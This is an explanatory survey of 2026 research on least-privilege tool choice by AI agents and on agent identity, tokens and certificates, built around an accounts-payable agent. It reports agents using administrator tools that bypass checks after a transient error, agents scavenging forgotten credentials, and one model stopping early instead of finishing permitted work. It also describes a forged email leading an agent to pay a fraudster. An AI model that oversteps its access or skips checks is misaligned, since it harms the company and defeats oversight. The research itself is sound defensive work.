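In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which tool agents pick when a less powerful one is enough for the task. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight domains: business, coding, databases, education, government, healthcare, infrastructure and media. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to change an employee's manager after a reorganisation. The agent can use one of three narrow tools that go through the normal HR process, with its checks and logs, or one of three powerful tools that make the same change in other ways, such as writing directly to the employee database or updating every company directory with master credentials.

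Choosing a powerful tool would be sensible if a narrow one couldn't do the job, so Yang and colleagues required each of the six tools to be sufficient for the task by itself. Two language models judged every tool from its description, and both had to rate it fully sufficient. Human reviewers then discarded scenarios where a narrow tool was insufficient, where only a powerful tool would work, or where the difference in power was unclear.

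The agent has five turns. The first call to each narrow tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The powerful tools always work the first time. A run counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool while there is a narrow one it hasn't tried.

The rate for the eleven models ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues summarise the result as 6 of 11 agents choosing excess privilege in more than 30% of cases. This matches the original figures, in which the six are Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, MiniMax-M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-v3.2. But the summary leaves out the scripted errors, which are important to interpreting the result. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool too early in 53 scenarios. It started with one in only five of those, and in the other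 48 it had already tried one or two narrow tools that failed.

Most models were especially likely to choose tools that used administrator rights or skipped a safety check. Qwen3.5-397B chose the more powerful tool in 45.7% of scenarios where that tool skipped a check, compared with 13.1% where it affected more people or systems than necessary. Models may choose tools that bypass the normal process because they also look like a way around whatever has just failed.

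### What agents do after an error

In one run, a user asked the small model Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The model called the normal enrolment tool and got a message that the service was momentarily unreachable and that it should retry. It switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, although it had two other narrow tools left to try.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran all 544 scenarios in October with eight models. They also ran the three smallest models without any errors. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without the errors and 56.6% with them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rates were 6.1% and 63.4%.

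The follow-up also shows that ToolPrivBench's measure misses many unnecessary uses of powerful tools. If an agent tries each of the three narrow tools once, gets an error each time and then uses a powerful tool, the benchmark doesn't count that use, even though a second call to any narrow tool would have worked. The table compares the seven models that both studies tested.

| Model | Powerful tool used too early, June | Same measure, October | Powerful tool used at any point, October | Task completed with narrow tools only, October |
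|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly restrained on the original measure, but it eventually used a powerful tool in most runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did, partly because it typically tried each narrow tool once, reported the failures and stopped. As a result, it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. Stopping is often right for a payment run, since the clerk can wait for the service to recover. The two studies report very different results for Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in how the models were run may explain some of the gap, but it is still a reason not to read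 too much into any single model's score.

### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

The October study mainly tested whether agents choose better when they can see how powerful each tool is. Parkinson and colleagues added a label to every tool description with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. A language model drafted the labels without being shown which tools were classed as powerful in the benchmark. The team compared the labels alone, an instruction to follow least privilege, both together, and a control that gave each tool's typical response time instead. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B.

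| What the model saw | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Task completed with narrow tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |

Labels alone cut early use of powerful tools by 19.3 percentage points. Adding response times to the descriptions didn't reduce it for any of the eight models, so the improvement came from the information about privilege and not just from longer descriptions. The rise in safe completion from 18.8% to 51.1% required both the labels and the instruction. This was the largest gain among the eight models, but GPT-5.2 reached a higher rate, 68.9%, with the instruction alone.

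Labels alone mostly delayed the use of a powerful tool. In one scenario, the user asked Qwen3.5-397B to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one narrow tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools, got three errors and then used the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction to retry a failed tool or try others at the same level first, it called the first narrow tool again, and this worked. The labels show which tools to try first, but not what to do once each has failed. Across all the scenarios, labels reduced this model's early use of powerful tools by 19.3 points but increased its delayed use by 15.1. Kimi K2.5 was an exception, as labels alone raised the share of tasks it completed safely from 5.5% to 14.2%.

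The instruction suits this benchmark unusually well because a second call to a narrow tool always succeeds. In a real outage, the second call might fail too, and the agent would then have to stop or ask someone.

Labels are easy to add, but they must come from a source that an attacker can't change. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the labels with random numbers, two small models still improved almost as much. This suggests that honest mistakes in the labels do little harm, but it also means a model may follow a wrong label, including one that a malicious tool supplier wrote.

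### Vague requests and convenient tools

Agents also choose more powerful skills and tools than they need when nothing has failed. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. The first part has 600 requests, and for each one the model chooses one of 20 skills, which are packages of instructions. The second part has 1,543 requests, and the model is given a skill with written limits and chooses tools to carry it out. Skills and tools have privilege levels from 0, for viewing, to 4, for bulk or administrative changes. The models don't see these levels, and in the first part they aren't told to prefer less privileged skills.

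The models failed on 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 52.7% (GPT-5.4) of the requests in the first part, mostly by choosing a skill with a higher level than necessary. They failed 3.3% to 16.7% of the time when the wording of the request was nearly explicit about how much authority the task needed, and 75.3% to 87.3% of the time when it hinted at a broader scope than the user needed. An instruction like "pay everything due this week" could easily hint at too broad a scope.

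Failure rates in the second part were 45.2% to 66.6%, and rose to 75.0% to 97.8% on requests where a powerful tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details. These figures probably exaggerate the danger. Li and colleagues count any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privileged, even if it is no more powerful than the correct ones, so a model that adds a harmless lookup fails just like one that picks an administrator's tool. They also count empty and unreadable answers as failures, which make up 22.8 percentage points of GPT-5.4's 66.6% failure rate.

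The first part is better evidence because it compares privilege levels directly. But Li and colleagues designed it so that every request has a single lowest privilege level that works, whereas many tasks in Microsoft's permission tables have no single smallest set of permissions.

### When the agent sets its own limits

Choosing a tool is easier than writing a complete list of permissions. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 realistic command-line tasks and asked them to decide which files an agent should be able to read, change or run for each one. The team compared the models' answers with permissions that people had reviewed, then tested whether the task still worked and whether attacks succeeded.

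Leading models often both left out permissions that the task needed and granted others that it didn't use or that exposed sensitive files. Giving models more time to reason didn't fix this. It made each model's errors more consistent, so some reliably granted too much access and others too little.

Yan and colleagues think models struggle because they have to find everything the task needs and reject everything else in one attempt. They instead have the model simulate the task and write a broad list of what it needs, then check whether each entry is justified and whether it is sensitive. This improved success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for the models that had been too strict, and made attacks less successful for every model tested.

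Models do much better when someone else lists the options. Xu had six frontier models choose from lists that mixed minimal permissions with larger ones, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. A permission is minimal if no other option sufficient for the task allows only part of what it allows. A minimal permission can still be a poor choice. In 22.1% of the decisions, another option on the list was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, such as the number of operations permitted.

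### Training agents to use less power

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably teach it to prefer narrow tools. Yang and colleagues tried an existing safety-training method on two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its over-privileged rate on ToolPrivBench also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's over-privileged rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5%.

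The paper's own defence trains the model directly to choose narrow tools over powerful ones. The model first imitates 1,994 worked examples, then practises on new scenarios and receives a reward for each run. The basic reward is 1 for finishing with narrow tools only and −1 for using a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones. Training cut Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate from 64.9% to 27.0% and barely changed its scores on general tests.

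Some of that improvement may again come from the model delaying its use of powerful tools rather than avoiding them. The model still earns a reward of 0.3 if it uses a powerful tool after trying every narrow one, and the benchmark's measure doesn't count such cases. The practice scenarios also follow the benchmark's pattern, in which a narrow tool fails once and then works. In the October study, the untrained Qwen3-8B fell to 16.2% on the same measure when given labels and the instruction, but it still used a powerful tool at some point in 63.4% of runs.

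Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks where it runs real commands in an isolated environment. Ordinary software scores each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and leaving lasting changes. Each task has an allowance for each kind. The excess is

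max(highest score during the run − allowance, 0)

calculated separately for each kind. If the task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix, for example, editing the code is excess. The software scores each action before it runs and again from its effects, so a blocked attempt still counts against the model.

After 1,500 training tasks, excess-authority events fell from 4.56% to 0.79% of runs on new tasks, and the share of runs completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. These results come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the agent from that training run completed 97.6% safely, while the agents from the other two completed about 86% safely.

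This training made no measurable difference on ToolPrivBench, where the over-privileged rate went from 45.2% to 45.0%. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, and the rate fell from 45.04% to 38.05%. The abstract calls this 6.99-point drop a reduction in excess-authority events, but it applies to ToolPrivBench, not to the 4.56% rate on the paper's own tasks. Adding the least-privilege instruction lowered the ToolPrivBench rate to 26.65%. The model seems to have learned to avoid over-privileged tools mainly in situations like those it was trained on.

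### Why training can't replace limits

The tool-choice benchmarks FORTIS and ToolPrivBench seem to have no published results for the newest leading models. FORTIS dates from May 2026 and includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. ToolPrivBench dates from June, and its October follow-up used no newer models. Newer models may well do better, but failure rates in FORTIS fell only slightly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from 52.7% to 51.2% in the first part and from 66.6% to 62.5% in the second.

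Training is most useful where outside limits are loose. If a service's narrowest permission covers hundreds of operations, a trained agent may use only the few it needs, so an error does less damage. It may also ask for extra permission less often, so the clerk has fewer prompts to read. Training might also help agents work under strict limits. *Permission Denied* (2026) evaluated 12 coding agents under strict company security policies and found that the policies' effect on performance and cost varied by model. None of the training studies tested whether a more restrained model does better under such policies.

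But a trained preference only makes a bad choice less likely. At Tu and Tu's rate of 0.79%, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks would still see about 79 excess-authority events. Attackers could raise that number by looking for situations the training didn't cover. Written limits have the same weakness, since the models in FORTIS were given each skill's limits and still chose tools outside them. Both Li and colleagues and Tu and Tu conclude that software outside the model has to enforce the limits. If a task never needs the database tool, the company can withhold it so that the agent can't use it, whatever its preferences.

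Preferring narrow tools also doesn't stop an agent from doing harm that requires only a narrow tool, such as paying invoice 1042 into a fraudster's account.

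## How an agent proves who it is and for whom it acts

If the company discovers that the money for invoice 1042 went to a fraudster, it will check the payment service's log to see who sent it. The entry might show the clerk, an account that several agents share, or one particular agent acting for the clerk. How the agent logged in determines both what the entry shows and whether the company can block that agent without stopping anyone else's work.

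### Three ways to log in

The quickest way for the clerk to set up an agent is to give it their password or run it on a laptop where they are already signed in. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that this kind of password sharing has quickly become common. The log then has the same entry whether the clerk or the agent made a payment. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so they can't later deny it. The clerk could falsely blame the agent for a payment, and the company could hold the clerk responsible for a mistake the agent made.

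A service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, keeps the agent's payments separate from the clerk's. But if five agents share the account, the log can't show which agent paid, or whether the clerk or a sales representative asked for the payment. Agents often use such an account through an API key, a fixed string of characters. NIST points out that an API key doesn't prove who is using it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs.

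The agent can also have an identity of its own and act for a named person.

| How the agent logs in | What the log shows | What the company can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| With the clerk's password | The clerk paid invoice 1042 | The clerk's password, which also locks out the clerk |
| Through a shared service account | The finance account paid invoice 1042 | The shared key, which stops every agent that uses it |
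| As itself, for the clerk | Agent 7 paid invoice 1042 for the clerk | Agent 7's credential, or only the clerk's permission for agent 7 |

An ordinary OAuth token, which the clerk approves in a browser, is better than a password. It can identify the software that received it, and the clerk can cancel it separately. But if all the company's agents share one registration with the authorization server, the log still won't show which one acted.

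*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) lists the minimum a log should record, including the agent, the person or system it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time and any later revocation. If the agent uses a shared password or a service account, a payment service can't record both the agent and the person or system it acted for.

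A separate identity is only useful if the agent can't use anyone else's. NIST warns that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. If the clerk's password is in a file on the same machine, the agent could try it after the payment service refuses its own request, and the attempt would be logged under the clerk's name. Companies that serve the public have a harder problem, because an agent that logs in with a password the customer gave it looks like the customer. NIST says the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to tie an agent's credential to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

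### Identity for running software

Engineers gave software its own identity long before AI agents. They call a running program a workload, and many companies identify workloads with SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address. The accounts-payable agent's might be

`spiffe://company.example/finance/ap-agent-7`

The first part names the trust domain, which is the set of systems that rely on the same issuer, and the rest names the workload. Anyone can type this identifier, so the agent also needs a credential that proves the identifier belongs to it. It gets one as follows:

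1. When the agent's harness starts, a provisioning program collects evidence about it, such as which machine it is on, how the company deployed it and whether anyone has altered its code.
2. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the program issues a credential that links the identifier to a public key. The harness holds the matching private key.
3. When the harness connects to the payment service, it uses the private key to prove that it controls the identifier. The service proves its own identity in the same exchange.
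4. The credential expires soon afterwards. The harness obtains a new one, and the provisioning program can check the evidence again.

The credential can be short-lived because software renews it automatically. If someone tampers with the harness, the provisioning program can refuse the next renewal.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is generalising this approach through its Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group. Kasselman and colleagues propose giving every agent exactly one WIMSE identifier, which can be a SPIFFE identifier. They also require the harness to keep all credentials away from the model.

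These checks, like Google's device tiers, cover the machine and the software but not what the model has read. An agent that has just opened a forged email will therefore pass them at the next renewal.

### Agent X, for person H, doing task T

A workload credential identifies only the agent. To pay invoice 1042 for the clerk, the agent needs an access token that also names the clerk. OAuth can produce one by combining two separate logins:

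1. The clerk signs in to the authorization server and approves the agent's request. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a login method that resists phishing, such as a passkey.
2. The authorization server returns a one-time code to the harness.
3. The harness exchanges the code for an access token, and uses its workload credential to prove which agent it is.
4. The authorization server signs a token that names both the agent and the clerk.

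The agent never learns the clerk's password. A thief who intercepts the code can't exchange it without also proving to be agent 7. The finished token might contain these fields, which the standard calls claims:

| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `client_id` | ap-agent-7 | The agent (X) |
| `sub` | clerk-h | The person it acts for (H) |
| `task` | payment-run-friday | The task (T) |
| `aud` | payment-service | The only service that should accept the token |
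| `scope` | invoices.pay | The permitted kind of action |
| `exp` | Friday 17:00 | When the token expires |

Kasselman and colleagues require the payment service to consider both the agent and the person when deciding whether to allow a request. The service can then apply both the clerk's payment limit and the agent's lower one, and refuse a request that names a sales representative in `sub`.

The `task` claim is the weak part of this credential. OAuth has standard places for the agent and the person, but `task` is a label that this company invented, and the payment service would need a definition of what "payment-run-friday" permits. Kasselman and colleagues' framework doesn't cover how to translate a task into permissions. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express details such as a payee and an amount, which brings the token closer to a capability for one invoice,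 but someone still has to supply the right details.

A confirmation in the chat window doesn't change the token. If the agent asks "Shall I pay this?" and the clerk clicks "Yes", the payment service has only the harness's report of the approval. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require the authorization server to make the final decision, for example after sending a prompt to the clerk's phone. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for such prompts isn't well suited to approvals in the middle of a task, and that handling these approvals needs more design work.

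Many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves, without contacting the authorization server. This is fast, but if the clerk cancels the permission on Friday morning, the service will keep accepting the token until it expires. The service can instead check the token with the authorization server or subscribe to a feed of security notices. Once a notice arrives, Kasselman and colleagues require the service to stop relying on the cancelled token and on its stored decisions.

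### Adding a sub-agent to the token

Suppose agent 7 reads the invoices and hands the payments to a separate payment agent. If it passes on its own token, the log will name agent 7 for payments that it didn't make. Token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, avoids this. The payment agent sends the authorization server two credentials, the token for the clerk's task and its own proof of identity. The server checks both and issues a new token:

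```json
{
  "sub": "clerk-h",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "invoices.pay",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "ap-agent-7"
    }
  }
}
```

The `act` claim, short for "actor", names whoever is acting for the person in `sub`. The outermost claim names the current actor, and each nested one names an earlier actor. This token shows that the payment agent is acting for the clerk and took over from agent 7. If the server left out the `act` claim, the payment agent would be impersonating the clerk, which the standard also permits.

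Under RFC 8693, the payment service may base its decision only on the current actor and the token's top-level claims. The nested names are informational. The service can log that agent 7 was involved, but it shouldn't refuse a payment because an earlier agent lacked permission. The authorization server has to apply any rule about earlier agents when it issues the token.

A new token doesn't automatically carry fewer permissions than the old one. The payment agent can ask for fewer, but the standard lets the authorization server decide what to grant. A macaroon's holder can narrow its permissions without contacting anyone, whereas token exchange involves the server in each handover, so the server has a record of every handover and can refuse one.

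Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in `client_id`, while RFC 8693 puts it in `act`, so a payment service that reads only one of these could log an incomplete delegation chain. Developers will probably need more guidance on this. According to the minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Paul Carleton said in June that the question of how agents should authenticate comes up in every conversation with companies about MCP, and he asked for the draft to include specific examples of delegation.

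### A thief with a token and an agent with a forged email

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so an attacker who finds one in a log file can use it until it expires. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which became RFC 9449 in 2023, ties the token to a private key:

1. The harness creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests an access token, it signs a short message with the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
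3. For each request to the payment service, the harness signs a new proof. The proof contains the request's method (such as POST, which sends data), its web address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the access token.
4. The payment service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and fits the method and address of the request.

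A thief who has only the token can't produce a valid proof, because the fingerprint of any other signing key won't match the one in the token. The service can also refuse a copied proof if it is too old or its unique number has already appeared. NIST says DPoP can prevent many kinds of token theft from succeeding. It can't help if the thief also takes the private key, or takes over the harness and uses the key there. Some machines can store the key in a separate chip, which makes it harder to copy.

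The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request. A payment service might use the address `/payments` for every payment and expect the invoice number, amount and account in the body. An attacker who controls a proxy between the harness and the service could change 1,840 euros to 18,400 and replace the account number, and the proof would still be valid. Encryption normally prevents such changes, but many companies decrypt traffic at a gateway before it reaches the service.

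A different method, HTTP Message Signatures, can close this gap. In the WIMSE version that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the agent also signs a hash of the message body, so any change to the amount or the account invalidates the signature.

Tokens can also leak inside the payment service, which may consist of many small programs that pass a request along. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a crash report and uses it to make a larger payment. They recommend that the service exchange the access token for a transaction token as soon as the request arrives. A transaction token is short-lived and applies to one transaction with fixed details, so an attacker can't use it to pay a different amount.

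None of this stops an agent from acting on a forged email. If the model writes a call to pay invoice 1042 into the fraudster's account, the harness still attaches the genuine token and signs a new proof with the genuine key.

| Request | With DPoP | With a signature that covers the body |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a token copied from a log | Refused | Refused |
| A hostile proxy changes the amount | Accepted | Refused |
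| The agent pays the account in a forged email | Accepted | Accepted |

Signing the body protects the fraudster's account number as well as it would protect supplier S's. The log entry will also be accurate, since agent 7 did make the payment while acting for the clerk. Enterprise Security Tech's report on joint guidance from several government agencies similarly warns that a compromised agent with too many permissions can approve payments while looking legitimate in the logs.

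After the loss, the company can still use the accurate entry to find every other payment that agent 7 made after reading the email, and to disable the agent while the clerk keeps working. But the entry doesn't show whether the clerk ever saw the new account number, so it doesn't settle who was responsible.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft already sells such a system, called Entra Agent ID. It adds accounts for agents to Entra, the directory service that many companies use to manage their employees' accounts. An administrator or developer creates each agent's account from a template called a blueprint. The agent can act on its own authority or for an employee who has signed in, in which case the token identifies both the agent and the employee. The company can name a person as the agent's sponsor, apply access rules to the agent and find its logins in the same records as everyone else's.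 It can disable a single agent or all the agents that share a blueprint.

Microsoft's documentation also implies that someone who steals a blueprint's credentials could pose as any agent with that blueprint, because the agents rely on those credentials to get their tokens. The company should therefore not put the accounts-payable agent under the same blueprint as an experimental chatbot.

Entra also applies its access rules mainly when an agent requests a token. It can refuse a token to an agent it rates as risky, but it doesn't check each payment the agent makes with a token it already has, so the payment service has to. Entra can't apply its rules for agents to one that uses an employee's password or an old service account, because it identifies that agent as an employee or an ordinary program.

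A separate account doesn't make the available permissions narrower, so the agent still has to choose from the Microsoft permission tables that Xu studied.

### Standards at the end of 2026

A company can build all of this from finished specifications, namely SPIFFE, OAuth, token exchange and DPoP. NIST (in its August post) recommends starting with established specifications instead of waiting for new protocols. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. However, companies don't yet have an agreed way to combine these specifications for agents.

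The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is the main attempt to provide one. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They define no new protocol because they think people working on agents often reinvent what already exists. Most speakers at the WIMSE group's June meeting supported the work. Yaron Sheffer did too, but said the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and didn't make clear when a company needs WIMSE, OAuth or both. Justin Richer, one of the group's chairs, asked what it means for an agent to look like a workload. His question is easy to answer for an agent on a company server, but harder for one that runs on the clerk's laptop with the clerk's files open.

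The group has since adopted the draft, which means it has agreed to work on the text. By 9 September, the IETF listed the version by Kasselman and colleagues as replaced by `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. "AIMS" stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's name for all the parts that issue, check and revoke an agent's identity. The draft isn't yet a standard, and its details can still change.

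*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts the framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer. A service sets up trust with the platform's issuer once and doesn't need to register each new agent. The platform never reassigns an agent's identifier, so an old log entry can't point to the wrong agent.

Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, argues that OAuth suits software whose developers know in advance which services it will call, whereas agents find services as they work. An OAuth client identifier from Google is not valid at GitHub, and SPIFFE mostly works within one company. AAuth gives each running copy of an agent its own key and an identifier of the form `aauth:name@domain`. Any service can look up the domain's published keys and check the agent's signature, even if it has never dealt with the agent before. A separate "person server" can represent the user, ask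 for consent and check each request against an approved description of the task.

This would help an agent that deals with hundreds of suppliers' systems. But a valid signature from an unfamiliar domain proves only that the request came from that domain, and a fraudster can register a domain too. The service still has to decide which domains and person servers to trust. AAuth is also at an earlier stage than AIMS. Its August draft had one author and didn't name a working group.

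NIST's project would put such standards into practice. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed that the agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) build and document working examples with commercial products. Much of the paper consists of questions, including whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task, how to tie an agent's identity to a person's, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

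The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk in November. The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI"). Galluzzo still describes the demonstration project as "planned".

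The project will at first cover only an organisation's internal agents, where it controls both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues may cover outside agents from untrusted sources in a later phase. If supplier S starts using an agent to send its invoices and announce changes to its bank details, the project's first examples won't show the company how to check that agent's identity.

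## Keeping one identity across sessions, changes and copies

The accounts-payable agent's credentials may expire every hour, but the company's records about the agent have to last much longer. If `ap-agent-7` sent money to the wrong account in March, the payment service should still be able to look that up in June. The agent's identifier therefore has to outlast the credentials that prove it, just as an employee keeps the same staff number when the company replaces their door pass.

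Keeping one identity for agent 7 is complicated because the company will probably give it a newer model, add tools, correct its stored notes and perhaps run a second copy at the end of the quarter. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises the questions of whether an agent is still the same agent after someone moves its memory to another system, and which of two copies is the original.

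### What makes it the same agent

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that two agents started from the same release have the same fingerprint of their model weights. The fingerprint shows which release an agent runs, but can't distinguish agents running the same release. The paper also proposes comparing an agent's behaviour with its description. In its example, an agent that is supposed to respond within 200 milliseconds takes 220, which raises a flag. The delay may mean that someone swapped the model, or just that the server is busy.

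*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent's identity by authorized lineage rather than by memory. Under this definition, two copies can hold identical memories and give identical answers about who they are, yet only one has the authority to continue as the original. When an agent moves to a new model or server, its successor is named in a single step, and any other copy is a replica or a descendant. On this view, someone with authority decides which agent is the same one and records the decision. That suits a payment service, which mainly needs to know whose record and permissions apply.

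*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual "instances", each roughly one chat session with one user. A session that someone saves and reloads keeps its identifier, because its earlier incidents still help explain its behaviour. If a session splits into two branches, each gets a new identifier linked to their common ancestor. The table combines these rules with authorized lineage into one possible policy for agent 7.

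| Change | Identifier | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The harness restarts from a saved state | Same | Same |
| The company installs a new model | Same, with a new version number | Suspended until someone approves the model |
| Someone adds or alters a tool | Same, with a new version number | Suspended until someone approves the tool |
| Someone edits the agent's memory | Same | Same, but the log shows who made the edit |
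| The company starts a second copy | New, with a link to agent 7 | None until someone grants them |

Chan and colleagues would give a system a new identifier when its underlying model changes. A version number serves much the same purpose, and it keeps the March incident on agent 7's record while showing that the old model was involved.

Changes to an agent's memory are the hardest to handle. A forged email that the agent reads in March can leave a false account number in its notes, and the agent may use that number in June. But the agent writes notes during every run, so suspending its permissions after each change to them would stop it from working.

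Bucci and colleagues leave open whether a task that runs for a few seconds every hour, each time with a new agent, should have one identity or many. It can have both if the company adds a run number to `ap-agent-7`. The log then shows which run made a payment, while limits and past incidents stay attached to `ap-agent-7`.

### A certificate that stops working when the tools change

An ordinary certificate remains valid when someone gives the agent a new tool. In an example from Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, an agent certified to write code and tests picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its credentials still work. Zhou's remedy is a "capability-bound certificate", where "capability" means what an agent can do with its tools, not an unforgeable reference in Hardy's sense. For agent 7, the issuer would sign:

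- the agent's identifier, its public key and the identity of its issuer;
- the provider, name and version of its model;
- a list of its tools, with the version, permissions and code fingerprint of each;
- its limits, such as the most sensitive credentials it may use and how far it may delegate;
- how closely its output should match if someone reruns the model on the same input;
- the dates between which the certificate is valid.

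When agent 7 asks to use the payment credential, a verifier makes four checks:

1. It follows the chain of signatures back to an issuer it trusts, and confirms that no certificate has looser limits than the one above it.
2. It computes a hash of the agent's current tool list and compares it with the hash in the certificate.
3. It checks that the payment credential is within the agent's limits.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

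Suppose someone connects agent 7 to a tool that edits suppliers' bank details. The hash changes, so the verifier refuses even an ordinary payment until the issuer signs a new certificate. Zhou deliberately leaves emails and notes out of the hash, because tools determine which actions are possible, while memory and conversation influence which ones the agent chooses. Checking the certificate therefore won't reveal the false account number in agent 7's notes.

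The checks are fast. Verifying the chain took about 97 microseconds, and hashing a list of 100 tools took 52. Including a tamper-evident log entry, the total was about 0.62 milliseconds, while a typical tool call takes 50 to 500. Zhou also ran seven attacks on a team of five agents that used real Claude models. The certificate checks caught five, including an added tool, an altered tool and a cheaper model in place of the declared one. The log and a rerun of the model caught the other two. There were no false alarms in 90 normal runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.3%. Ordinary OAuth caught none of the seven, but Zhou chose attacks that correspond to the framework's own requirements, so the result is weak evidence of how the two would compare on other attacks.

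The guarantee holds only if certificate issuers are honest and uncompromised and the verifier has a truthful list of the current tools. A compromised harness may supply a false list. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description, such as its name, version and interface, so the supplier can change the code without changing the hash. This seems a serious gap for agents that rely mostly on other companies' services.

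Frequent updates are another problem. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year, and considers the computing time negligible because each operation takes less than 100 microseconds. But the framework requires a person or organisation to approve every change explicitly, and reviewing a change takes far longer than signing it. Zhou suggests accepting a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. That would save work, but some changes would get through without a review.

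The certificate names a model but can't prove that this model produced a given answer. Zhou's check therefore also reruns the declared model on recorded inputs and compares the results character by character. How well this works depends on the model. On average, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same prompt matched in 98.7% of characters and two runs of Kimi K2.5 in 16.9%, compared with 11.4% for two different models.

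Even a long series of successful reruns leaves some doubt. If a substitute model gives a detectably different answer on a share p of prompts, it passes n checks on randomly chosen prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After 50 passes in a row, Zhou can say with 99% confidence that p is at most about 9%. A model altered to misbehave only on supplier S's invoices could easily have a p below that limit.

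### AgentKernel's identity cards

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an operating-system layer for agents that limits what a newly added tool can do instead of detecting that it was added. A trusted local program, the kernel, holds the agent's private key and signs on its behalf, so the agent's own code never handles the key. An identity card, signed by a central registry, ties that key to the agent's developer, code and operator, and to the setting in which the agent runs.

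The card also limits what the agent may ever do. When agent 7 calls a tool, the kernel permits only what both the card and the tool's own declaration allow. A new tool for reading delivery records could therefore work immediately if the card covers it, whereas under Zhou's scheme adding the tool would invalidate the certificate. But if the card allows more than the agent's current job needs, a new tool can use the extra permissions without anyone approving it.

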